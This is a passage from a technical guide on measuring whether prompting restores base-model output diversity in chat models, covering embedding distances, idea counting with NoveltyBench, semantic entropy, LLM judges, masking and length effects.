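
1. Pool the usable answers from the base model, direct prompting and the prompt under test, then shuffle them and hide their source. Direct answers alone may not contain enough different ideas. In the running example, they contain only one.
2. Write down what counts as the same idea, and label every answer, or a random sample, from its text alone. The labeller can be a person or a language model that wrote none of the answers.
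3. Calculate the average distance between answers with the same idea and between answers with different ideas.
4. Check how far the two sets of distances overlap, for example with the 73% statistic above.
5. Repeat the calculation with a second embedding model, since a similarity of 0.8 in one model has no fixed equivalent in another.

The labelling rule affects the result. If it treats a stream and a current as separate ideas, some near-paraphrases move into the different-idea group and raise its average similarity. The tester should settle the rule before looking at scores, and ideally report results for both a coarser and a finer version of it.

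If a request produces too few ideas, the tester can write some answers by hand, such as ten metaphors with different ideas and several paraphrases of each. These give the distance between answers that share an idea and between answers that don't, without any labelling. However, one person's sentences may share a style that the models' answers lack.

With both distances known, the mean distance D becomes easier to interpret. If w is the share of pairs with different ideas, then

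D = w × different + (1 − w) × same,

and therefore

w = (D − same) / (different − same).

In the running example, "same" is 0.15 and "different" is 0.30. The usable base answers have a D of 0.30, so w is 1. The prompted answers have a D of 0.24, so w is 0.6, which agrees with the nine pairs out of 15 counted earlier. On this scale the prompted model reaches 60% of the base model's diversity, whereas dividing the two D values directly would give 80%.

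The raw ratio is higher because it counts rewording as diversity. Six paraphrases of the river metaphor, with a typical similarity of 0.85, would have a D of 0.15, half the base model's score, even though they express only one idea. On the corrected scale, they score zero.

Direct prompting scores −0.67 because its answers are closer together than ordinary paraphrases. A negative value indicates that the model is repeating its wording as well as its idea. Since a share of pairs cannot be negative, the tester can report the value as zero with a note.

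The formula is useful when thousands of answers have embeddings but only a sample of a few hundred have labels. If every answer has a label, the tester can count the different-idea pairs directly. Applying the formula beyond the labelled sample relies on the two distances being about the same in every condition, which may not be true. Base models often write more loosely than chat models, so two answers with the same idea may lie further apart if they come from a base model. If the labelled sample shows such a difference, each condition needs its own pair of distances.

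## Functional equivalence and counting ideas

To count the ideas in a set of answers, a tester has to decide which answers express the same idea. An average distance between embeddings does not provide this count. One practical rule is to group two answers together if the second would be of no use to someone who already has the first. By this rule, the four water metaphors in the running example count as one idea.

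Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that proposed verbalized sampling, built the benchmark *NOVELTYBENCH*. It treats two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For instance, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

### How NoveltyBench counts answers

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The team wrote 100 of them, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), questions with many correct answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out requests that seemed to allow varied answers. Its choices agreed with human labels on 85 of the 100 prompts the team checked.

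To apply the rule automatically, the team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different and trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 1,000 of them. This classifier matched the human label on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. Even if 79% is correct, the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 86% because the test set is small. BLEU, ROUGE and an embedding-based score all did worse than the classifier.

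The program then groups k answers, normally ten, one at a time. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group and puts it in the first group where the classifier finds a match. If there is no match, the answer starts a new group. Distinct-k is the number of groups at the end.

A second score, utility-k, also takes quality into account:

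utility-k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ.

Here newᵢ is 1 if the i-th answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an old one. Its quality, uᵢ, is scored from 1 to 10 by a reward model. The patience p is the chance that the user asks for another answer after each one. At the benchmark's setting of 0.8, a user sees about 4.5 of ten answers on average, so late ideas add little to the score. The fraction at the front caps the score at 10.

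### Scores for chat models and base models

In 2025 the team tested 20 chat models at temperature 1. Out of ten answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 different ones on average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 and Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74. Larger models usually varied less. For example, Gemma 2 gave 5.66 different answers at 2 billion parameters and 3.03 at 27 billion. But some of the small models' variety was of little use. Llama 3.2 1B gave the highest number of different answers of any model, but its utility was only 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

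For a human baseline, eight members of the team answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked which car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, one of them a 2025 model. All five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The human baseline reflects variety between people, since each person would probably name the same car every time.

The team then tried four ways of getting eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro:

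- repeating the prompt in separate calls;
- paraphrasing the prompt for each call;
- adding a system prompt that told the model to give each user a novel answer;
- asking for a different answer in the same conversation.

Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. Asking again in the same conversation brought all three models roughly to the human level, but the models could see their earlier answers, whereas each person gave one answer per prompt. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues conclude that this diversity has to be deliberately elicited.

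All 20 models were chat models, so the benchmark's results cannot show whether any of these prompts restores base-model diversity. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They applied the same grouping to ten answers per prompt, using a subset of WildChat prompts. The base model averaged 8.13 different answers and the chat model 2.58, so the chat model with direct prompting gave 32% as many different answers as the base model.

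The base model's count of eight probably includes many groups of text that no user wants. Its average quality score was 1.28, against 7.62 for the chat model. If those scores use the benchmark's scale of 1 to 10, the typical base-model answer was close to the worst possible. The classifier was also trained on pairs written by chat models, so its accuracy on rambling base-model text is unknown.

Two papers report newer scores for chat models. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses the original prompts. In its results table, "Base" means only that a model had not yet had the paper's additional training. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how an assistant's memory of past conversations narrows its answers, and the figures below come from its condition without memory.

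| Model | Type | Prompts | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Base | WildChat subset | 8.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | Chat | WildChat subset | 2.58 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Chat | NoveltyBench, WildChat part | 7.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | Chat | NoveltyBench, WildChat part | 3.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Chat | NoveltyBench, WildChat part | 1.83 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Chat | MemBubble | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat | MemBubble | 3.58 |
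| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Chat | MemBubble | 2.30 |

GPT-6-Sol's score of 3.67 does not show that it is more varied than GPT-4o, which scored 2.88, because the scores come from different tests. Tan and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn varied answers in a pilot. The five pilot answers to each request had to include at least three different ones, and none could appear more than twice. The researchers also grouped answers by a different method. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both tests, scored 2.49 on NoveltyBench and 2.82 on MemBubble.

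Counting ideas can reveal a loss of diversity that lexical measures miss. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with Darling, a method that targets quality and diversity together, and also trained them for quality alone. After the quality-only training, the number of different answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while its share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number of different answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31, while the share of distinct sequences rose.

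### Counting the metaphors

In the running example, a plain count credits the prompted chat model with three ideas but ignores that flowing water takes four of the six places. Class entropy accounts for this. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

H = −Σ p log p, and effective number = exp(H).

The effective number is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy, H. For shares of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, H is 0.868 with natural logarithms, and the effective number is e^H, or 2.38. Tan and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so for their H the effective number is 2^H.

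| Answers | Number | Different ideas | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Chat model, prompted | 6 | 3 | 2.38 |
| Base model, usable only | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Base model, all | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

The recovery ratio against the usable base answers is 75% by the plain count and 60% by the effective number. As with the Vendi score, a fair comparison needs sets of the same size. Four prompted answers picked at random contain 2.33 ideas on average, with an average effective number of 2.13, which lowers the ratios to 58% and 53%.

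Utility also depends on the order of the answers. If every usable answer has a quality of 8 and the footer and fragment have a quality of 1, then with six answers direct prompting scores 2.17, the prompted model 3.77 and the base model 6.60. The prompted model would have scored 5.29 if the thief and the sculptor had come second and third instead of last. When the answers come from separate calls, their order is arbitrary, so the tester should average the score over many shuffles. When they come from a single list, the tester should keep their order because it is part of what the user receives.

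### Grouping by mutual entailment

Another common method comes from research on detecting when a model is unsure of a fact. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups answers using an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. The entropy over these groups is called semantic entropy.

Automatic grouping works tolerably well where people can easily agree on what an answer means. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic groupings with a human rater's. Two versions of mutual entailment and an embedding method each agreed with the rater on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs.

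Longer answers cause trouble because one extra detail can break the equivalence. "Charles Darwin" does not imply that Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, so a short answer and a long one can fail the test even though both name the right author. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to 1,000 questions. The entailment model gave these pairs an entailment probability of only 0.291, averaged over both directions. In *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), adding "like humans and dogs" to a correct description of mammals also broke the equivalence.

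*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes an extreme case in which several answers correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented details about its region or history. The entropy came out near its maximum, which would normally indicate high uncertainty, even though the answers agreed on the capital. The remedy was to extract the short answer first and group only that. For metaphors about time, the corresponding step is to extract what time is compared to.

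Without that step, a strict entailment model might put rivers that never stop, never rest, never wait and never sleep into four separate groups. Direct prompting would then have an effective number of 3.46, although all six answers use the same river image.

Stories are even less likely to pass the test. Karouzos and colleagues found that an entailment-based diversity score stayed above 1.0 for all their post-trained models on fiction prompts, even though the stories' embeddings had converged. They conclude that the models still write logically distinct narratives. That may be strictly true, but two stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper are logically distinct even if only the keepers' names differ, so logical distinctness is weak evidence that a reader would want both.

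### Language models as judges

A language model can apply a looser rule if the tester explains it. In *Intent Factored Generation*, Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) keep the mutual entailment rule but ask a language model to apply it to each pair of answers. Tan and colleagues instead give all ten answers to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ask it to sort them into functionally equivalent groups in one step. This replaces up to 45 comparisons, and the model can apply one standard to the whole set. However, a long set may be harder to sort accurately, and a single misplaced answer can change the count.

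Springer and colleagues use labels instead of comparisons. For their story test, Qwen3-30B gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including location, genre, narrative structure and the main character's name. They then averaged the entropy of the labels over the attributes. The labels show which parts of a story vary, but renaming the main character raises the score, whereas it does not count as a difference in NoveltyBench.

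What counts as a useful difference also depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, define eight types of task, each with its own rule for which differences count. Here are five of them.

| Request | What makes two answers different |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing, since only one answer is correct |
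| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different correct country |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | A different way of reaching the answer |
| Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view |

To check these rules, they collected 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers from every type except mathematics. Eleven people labelled each pair as the same or different, using only the general idea of a meaningful difference. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the majority label.

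| Measure | All tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o with the task's rule | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the task's rule | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the task's rule | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across all tasks, the judges were clearly better than the classifier. Part of their advantage comes from easy cases, such as recognizing that two answers name the same country. In creative writing, the relevant category for metaphors and stories, embeddings did better than two of the three judges. But 15 creative pairs are too few to rank the measures, and people agreed with each other least often on those pairs.

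Jain and colleagues used the same rules to write prompts for variety. For creative requests, the prompt told the model to vary elements such as tone, genre and point of view. This produced more functionally different answers than general prompts for diversity did. However, the judges looked for the same kinds of difference that the prompt named, which gave it an advantage on this measure. On questions with one correct answer, the general prompts led the model to give about two different answers out of five, at least one of which must have been wrong.

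Their preliminary experiments also suggest that functional diversity does not always collapse during alignment, even when the model's next-token probabilities become more concentrated. The choice of rule can therefore affect the measured loss of diversity from post-training, which is the starting point of a recovery test.

A judge from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots, and Springer and colleagues used a Qwen judge to label stories by Qwen models. Shared blind spots probably don't explain their result, because the same judge also labelled the base models' stories and found a similar gap in Llama. In Jain and colleagues' test, GPT-4o judged its own answers and agreed with people almost as often as the other two judges did.

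Using a judge from another company does not guarantee independence either. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) paired research questions by GPT-5.5 with questions derived from human authors' work and asked which in each pair was less obvious. One human expert preferred the human-derived question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%. Judging novelty differs from grouping answers, but the result shows that models from several companies can share a preference that experts lack. Ahmed and colleagues report that semantic entropy was consistent across judges, which is good evidence that the measure is stable but does not show that people would group the answers the same way.

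### Errors in the count

Grouping assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Real judgments do not always follow this pattern. For example, a judge may match "time is a river that steals its banks" with both "time is a river" and "time is a thief", but not match those two with each other.

NoveltyBench's procedure can then give different counts for the same answers, depending on their order. If the river and the thief come first, they start two groups, and the mixed metaphor joins one of them. If the order is river, mixed metaphor, thief, the first two form a group, and the program compares the thief with one of them at random. Half the time it picks the mixed metaphor, finds a match and puts all three in one group. *Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges the same problem with mutual entailment.

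The order in which answers are grouped may have little effect in practice. *Functional Entropy* (2026) regrouped sets of ten code answers in ten random orders, and the scores correlated above 0.94 between runs in 10 of 12 settings and above 0.82 in the other two. But two programs either behave alike or they don't, so borderline cases are probably rarer among programs than among metaphors. High correlations also would not reveal a change that raised or lowered all the counts together.

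Classifier errors are a more serious problem because one answer may need many comparisons. Suppose the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, independently for each pair. Ten answers with ten different ideas then form only about 5.5 groups on average, because each new answer has several chances of a false match. Ten answers with the same idea form about 2.0 groups. The average measured count therefore ranges from about 2 to 5.5 instead of 1 to 10, so a prompted model would look closer to its base model than it is.

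Real errors are less evenly spread than that. The Llama 3 base model could hardly have averaged 8.13 groups if one in five comparisons had produced a false match, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could hardly have averaged 1.76 if one in five had produced a false split. The classifier presumably makes most of its mistakes on borderline pairs, which are the pairs that matter when a prompt has produced new versions of an old idea.

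Long answers add another source of error. Li and colleagues point out that the original classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so it can miss a difference that appears late in a story. They trained a replacement that reads 8,192 tokens, but reading more text doesn't settle which differences should count. In their example, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. Two of the four answers recommend Bellroy for different reasons, and Li and colleagues call these two meaningfully distinct, even though the second repeats the first for a user who asked only for a shop.

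When comparing a chat model with a base model, a tester can check the grouping by labelling about 200 pairs by hand, half of them from the base model, and reporting false matches and false splits separately for each model. It helps to include some pairs that the classifier or judge found difficult, because random pairs may be too easy. Repeating the grouping in several random orders shows how much the count depends on chance. If the answers are single names, as in the request for a shade of blue, it is usually enough to standardize spelling and capitals and then match the names.

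## Finding paraphrase where ideas have not changed

A chat model can change every word of an answer without changing the idea, as the water metaphors in the running example show. So when a prompt for variety raises lexical or embedding diversity, the tester still has to check whether the answers contain new ideas.

A request for variety rarely specifies what should vary. If a user asks for five different stories, the model can comply by renaming the hero, moving the plot from Maine to Norway or choosing rarer verbs. There is a simple reason to expect this from a model whose answers have collapsed. The probability of an answer is

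P(answer) = P(idea) × P(wording | idea).

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 95% of its metaphors for time and has 100 equally likely ways to word the comparison (both figures are invented). If the instruction only stops the model from repeating a sentence, then after five river metaphors the next one still has a 94.8% chance of being a river. The model would have to use up 95 of its 100 river sentences before it became more likely to choose something other than a river.

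### Wording and meaning in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured wording and meaning separately at each stage of post-training. They tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing fiction, and drew 16 answers per prompt. One checkpoint was the base model. The others came from three lines of training:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two other models. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning followed.
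- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) went through the same stages, but its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million answers from more varied sources, without the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Average embedding diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. Over the same 15 tasks, the average lexical score, EAD, rose from 0.42 to 0.58 in both. It did not rise everywhere. On two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of programming problems and one set of news summaries, lexical diversity fell too. The contrast was sharpest for fiction:

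| Stage | Think, lexical | Think, embedding | Instruct, lexical | Instruct, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Preference optimization | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Most of the change in both scores happened during supervised fine-tuning. Across all tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity at that stage and another 4% in preference optimization, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The Instruct line lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average, although a language model rated their stories no better than the base model's.

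Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep early loss of diversity to its narrow training data, in which two related models wrote all the answers. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison with Instruct does not isolate the cause. Instruct's fine-tuning began from a model that had already lost diversity, so its higher score partly reflects the effect of retraining such a model.

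They also conclude that the trained models express "semantically identical content" in varied words, but the scores don't support "identical". Answers with different ideas often have quite similar embeddings, and nobody labelled the ideas in these stories. The stories became closer in meaning while their wording became more varied, which is a good reason to look for paraphrase but doesn't show how much there was.

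### Repetition inside the base model's answers

The base model's lexical score of 0.23 for fiction is suspiciously low for a model whose stories differ so much in meaning. One possible cause is repetition within each story. EAD pools the words of all 16 answers, so a story that repeats itself lowers the score just as overlap between stories does. Suppose one answer repeats "the river took my watch" four times and another repeats "a thief sold every hour" four times. The two answers share no words, but only 10 of their 40 words are distinct, so distinct-1 is 0.25, about the same as for the six nearly identical river metaphors under direct prompting.

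Karouzos and colleagues did not measure such loops, but their check of the sampling settings gives some indirect evidence. The base model's lexical score for fiction was 0.23 at the lower-temperature settings they used for every model and 0.36 at its recommended settings. The settings therefore account for about a fifth of the gap between 0.23 and the Think model's 0.80.

The pattern across tasks also fits repetition, since longer texts have more room for loops. The four tasks with the longest answers were fiction, contested questions about values, difficult user requests and predicting a program's output. The base model had its four lowest lexical scores on these tasks (0.23 to 0.31), and the lower temperature setting reduced its scores the most there, by 28% to 37%. Length alone can also lower EAD, but the final Think and Instruct models scored 0.50 to 0.80 on the same tasks. Length could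 still be the main cause if the base model's answers were far longer than theirs. This can't be checked from the paper, which reports lengths only as averages over all 13 models.

Repetition probably explains part of the base model's low score, but how much is unknown, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.80 doesn't measure how much more the Think model paraphrases than the base model. A tester can find out by calculating distinct-n for each answer separately and measuring the overlap between answers with self-BLEU. If both are low for the base model, its low pooled score comes from repetition within answers.

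### Startling prompts and countable ideas

The Olmo 3 results concern training. For prompting, the most direct evidence is an experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues reworded "Write a metaphor about time" and eleven similar requests. They used 15 chat models and drew 50 answers from each model for every topic and wording, with one answer per call. There were five rewordings:

- The mildest added the word "creative".
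- Another asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés.
- A third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain.
- The fourth told the model that it was "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery".
- The last told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five prompts raised average embedding diversity, within each model and across the pooled answers of all 15 models. The poet prompt had the largest effect, and its answers were about a quarter shorter than the originals, so longer answers cannot explain the gain. Claude Fable 5 labelled samples of 100 answers per topic for the original prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid what other models would write, to test whether the answers also contained more ideas.

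| Pooled answers, averaged over topics | Original prompt | Poet prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.341 | 0.443 | +30% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | +19% |

The last increase was not statistically significant, and the other labelled rewording gave almost the same number of ideas (3.97). Anyone who reported only the effective rank would have said the prompt nearly tripled diversity.

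Besides producing paraphrases, the prompt made the models use their most common metaphor less often, though the number of common ideas hardly changed. Among answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34% with the poet prompt and to 35% with the other rewording. Its share of all answers fell further, from 39% to 18% and 20% respectively, but part of that drop occurred simply because more answers were left unclassified.

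The unclassified answers are the main weakness of this test. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it. A metaphor that appeared once therefore went into the same group as an answer with no clear idea, and this group grew from 20% of answers to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these answers contained many rare new ideas or were merely hard to classify.

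A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let u be the unclassified share and H the entropy of the ideas among the classified answers. If each unclassified answer had an idea of its own, the entropy of all 100 answers would be

u log 100 + (1 − u) × [H − log(1 − u)].

With the average figures above, the effective number would then rise from about 8 to between 19 and 24. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from a slight increase in the number of ideas to a tripling. A good prompt for variety should produce many ideas that appear only once or twice, so a rule that discards those ideas is badly suited to testing such a prompt.

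The labels also describe the pooled answers of all 15 models, with only about seven answers from each model in a sample. If the prompt led one model to use an idea that another model already used often, that model's answers became more varied, but the pool gained no new idea. Testing whether prompting restores a particular model's diversity requires separate labels for that model and for its base model, which this experiment did not include.

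Answers can also move away from the usual idea without becoming more different from one another. Carichon and colleagues tested models on design problems and measured each idea's distance from the ideas that ordinary prompts produced. They separately measured the average distance among the ideas. Qwen3's ideas were farther than Grok's from the ordinary ones (0.509 against 0.481) but closer to one another (0.403 against 0.482).

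### Masking names, numbers and quotations

Some superficial changes, such as different names and places, are easy to remove before scoring. The tester replaces these details with fixed labels, which is called masking, and recalculates the diversity scores. If much of the gain disappears, that part came from the details.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* applied this to mathematics problems and to feedback on school essays. In the problems, GPT-5-nano replaced names, variables and numbers with labels such as "whole number". In the feedback, it replaced quotations from the essay and any wording that the feedback suggested. The researchers then compared the models' work with problems from a published curriculum and comments by teachers. These are the self-BLEU scores for the mathematics problems, where lower means more varied:

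| Source of the problems | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Published curriculum | 0.394 | 0.602 |
| GPT-5.2, direct prompting | 0.852 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.516 | 0.716 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, direct prompting | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.462 | 0.615 |

Verbalized sampling improved GPT-5.2's score by 0.336 on the original text and by 0.163 on the masked text, so masking removed about half of the gain. For Gemini, masking removed about a third. The paper treats the part of the gain that masking removed as superficial variation.

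That reading goes too far, because masking also made the curriculum's problems look much more alike. Every masked text contains the same few labels, which compresses the whole scale. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between direct prompting and the curriculum the prompt closed. For GPT-5.2, it closed 73% of the gap before masking and 59% after, so some of the gain was superficial. For Gemini, it closed 83% before and 95% after, which gives no sign of superficial variation. In a test against a base model, the tester should mask the base model's answers in the same way and compare against their masked score.

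The feedback results also varied. With verbalized sampling, GPT-5.2's small gain in embedding diversity stayed about the same after masking, while Gemini's even smaller gain disappeared.

Labels for the kind of work each problem required give clearer evidence that prompts for diversity changed the wording of problems much more than the mix. Under direct prompting, 81% of the models' problems required students to compute something, compared with about 49% in the curriculum. Prompts for diversity reduced this to 64%, about halfway to the curriculum's share. But problems that required students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained as rare as before. The vocabulary of problems about interpreting a result grew by 91%, although these problems were still a very small share of the total.

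Masking finds swapped details but not paraphrase, as three invented plots show:

- Mara tends a lighthouse in Maine and finds old letters.
- Tomas tends a lighthouse in Norway and finds old letters.
- At a beacon near Bergen, Ines uncovers forgotten mail.

Replacing names and places with the labels NAME and PLACE raises the ROUGE-L overlap between the first two plots from 0.80 to 1.00. It raises the overlap between the first and third only from 0.11 to 0.21, although the plot is the same. A person or a language model has to read the third version to recognise that it has the same plot.

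Choosing what to mask also requires judging what matters. Moving a lighthouse story from Maine to Norway may change nothing important, but moving it to a space station might change the whole plot. Reporting scores both with and without masking is safer than relying on the masked scores alone.

### Conversations that gain words but not subjects

Vocabulary can also grow within one long conversation while the subject matter stays narrow. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a chat model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, and repeated this three times for each of five models. The number of different words kept growing throughout, but after the first 500 rounds, the average cosine distance from the opening ten rounds was only 0.192. In a comparison matched for topic and length, Reddit discussions moved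 further from their starting point.

The two measures work differently, which weakens the contrast between words and meaning. A cumulative count of different words can never fall, and it will grow in almost any conversation. Distance from the opening can level off even while the conversation keeps changing subject, if each new subject is about equally far from the first. Kong and colleagues therefore also calculated a Vendi score on equal amounts of text from early and late in the conversations. It fell by 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.038, which supports a small narrowing of meaning.

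They then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including changes to the prompt, one of which explicitly asked for diversity. None reliably broadened the range of meaning in a coherent way, though with three runs per condition the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Two of the failures are useful warnings about the measures:

- Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of the Phi-4 model about 36-fold, while its distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Much of that vocabulary was probably noise, so this is a case of broken text rather than paraphrase.
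- Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate runs of a Qwen model more distant from each other. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that each run was repeating its own nonsense.

These conversations most resemble ones in which a user keeps asking for "another one", unlike a test in which every answer responds to the same request. When a user keeps asking this way, the tester should count the new ideas each further turn adds rather than new words, since the vocabulary will nearly always grow.

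### When a shared style hides different ideas

The opposite mistake is to count different ideas as repetition because they share a style. Suppose a chat model writes "Time is a patient river", then repeats the sentence with "river" replaced by "thief", "sculptor", "glacier", "candle" and "train". The six answers contain six ideas but use only 10 different words out of 30, so distinct-1 is 0.33. The prompted answers in the running example contain only three ideas but score 0.95, so a tester who used only distinct-1 would wrongly choose them as the more diverse set.

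Embeddings are open to the same error. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from different embedding groups, the typical similarity was above *Artificial Hivemind*'s threshold of 0.8 for 11 of the 50 requests. A chat model that uses the same length, layout and tone for every answer may score as collapsed on such a request even if its answers contain many different ideas.

Olmo 3 may be a real case. On contested questions about values, the Think model's embedding diversity was 78% lower than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues also scored whether pairs of answers implied or contradicted each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction. The Think model scored 1.04, close to the base model's 1.09, while the Instruct model scored 0.95. The Think model's answers may therefore still have taken different sides, in very similar prose. They could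 not tell whether these were real differences in opinion or just inconsistency. The classifier behind the score was also designed for single sentences rather than long answers, so someone would need to read the answers to find out.

### A procedure for checking

The following steps check for both errors. The tester starts with equal numbers of answers from the base model, direct prompting and the prompt under test.

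1. **Score all three levels on the same answers.** Use one lexical measure, one embedding measure and a count of ideas. Calculate the lexical measure within answers as well as between them, so that loops in the base model's text don't pass for overlap between its answers.
2. **Mask and score again.** Replace names, places, numbers and quotations in every condition, and compare the prompted model's masked score with the base model's masked score.
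3. **Extract the ideas before grouping them.** Shuffle the answers and hide their source. One person or language model writes down the idea of each answer in a few plain words, such as "time as flowing water". Another then groups these notes without seeing the answers, so neither varied wording nor a shared style can influence the grouping directly.
4. **Keep the rare ideas.** Use separate labels for an idea that appears only once and for an answer with no clear idea. Report both shares, because a prompt that increases the first has worked and a prompt that increases the second has not.
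5. **Read the largest group in full.** Check whether someone who had rejected one of its answers would have any use for the others. Then read some pairs that have very similar embeddings but different labels, which is where a shared style is most likely to have hidden a new idea.

The combination of scores suggests what the prompt did, compared with direct prompting:

| Lexical diversity | Embedding diversity | Number of ideas | Likely explanation |
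|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Little change | Little change | The same ideas in new words |
| Up | Up | Little change | New words and details, or rare ideas that the labels missed |
| Little change | Little change | Up | New ideas in a fixed style |
| Up | Up | Up | New ideas, as long as the answers are usable |

In the running example, all three scores rise, so the prompted chat model falls in the last row. Its largest group is still worth reading because it holds four of the six answers, and all four repeat the river that direct prompting had already produced.

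## Adjusting for answer length

A prompt for variety often changes how long the answers are, and base and chat models usually write at different lengths even without one. Length affects every measure of diversity, so it may account for part of a difference in scores. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out that instruction-tuned models tend to write longer answers than base models, and that several common measures give longer text lower scores. These measures therefore make diversity collapse look worse than it is. They also make prompts for lists look more effective than they are, because those prompts tend to shorten answers, by about two thirds in one test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*.

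### How length changes the scores

Distinct-n falls as text gets longer, even if the word distribution stays the same. Liu and colleagues, who proposed EAD, drew texts of different lengths from one fixed distribution, and the longer texts scored much lower.

An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half of a model's words come from 20 equally common function words, such as "the" and "of", and half from 2,000 equally common content words. Six answers then have these expected scores:

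| Length of each answer | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 words | 0.36 | 0.38 |

If the base model and the prompted chat model chose words in exactly the same way, but the base model wrote 100 words per answer and the chat model wrote 500, the recovery ratio by distinct-1 would be 72%. EAD would raise it only to 75%, because it assumes that every word is equally common, and real text repeats its common words much sooner than that assumption predicts.

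The compression ratio also makes long answers look less varied. It tends to rise with length because the program has more earlier strings to point back to as it processes more text.

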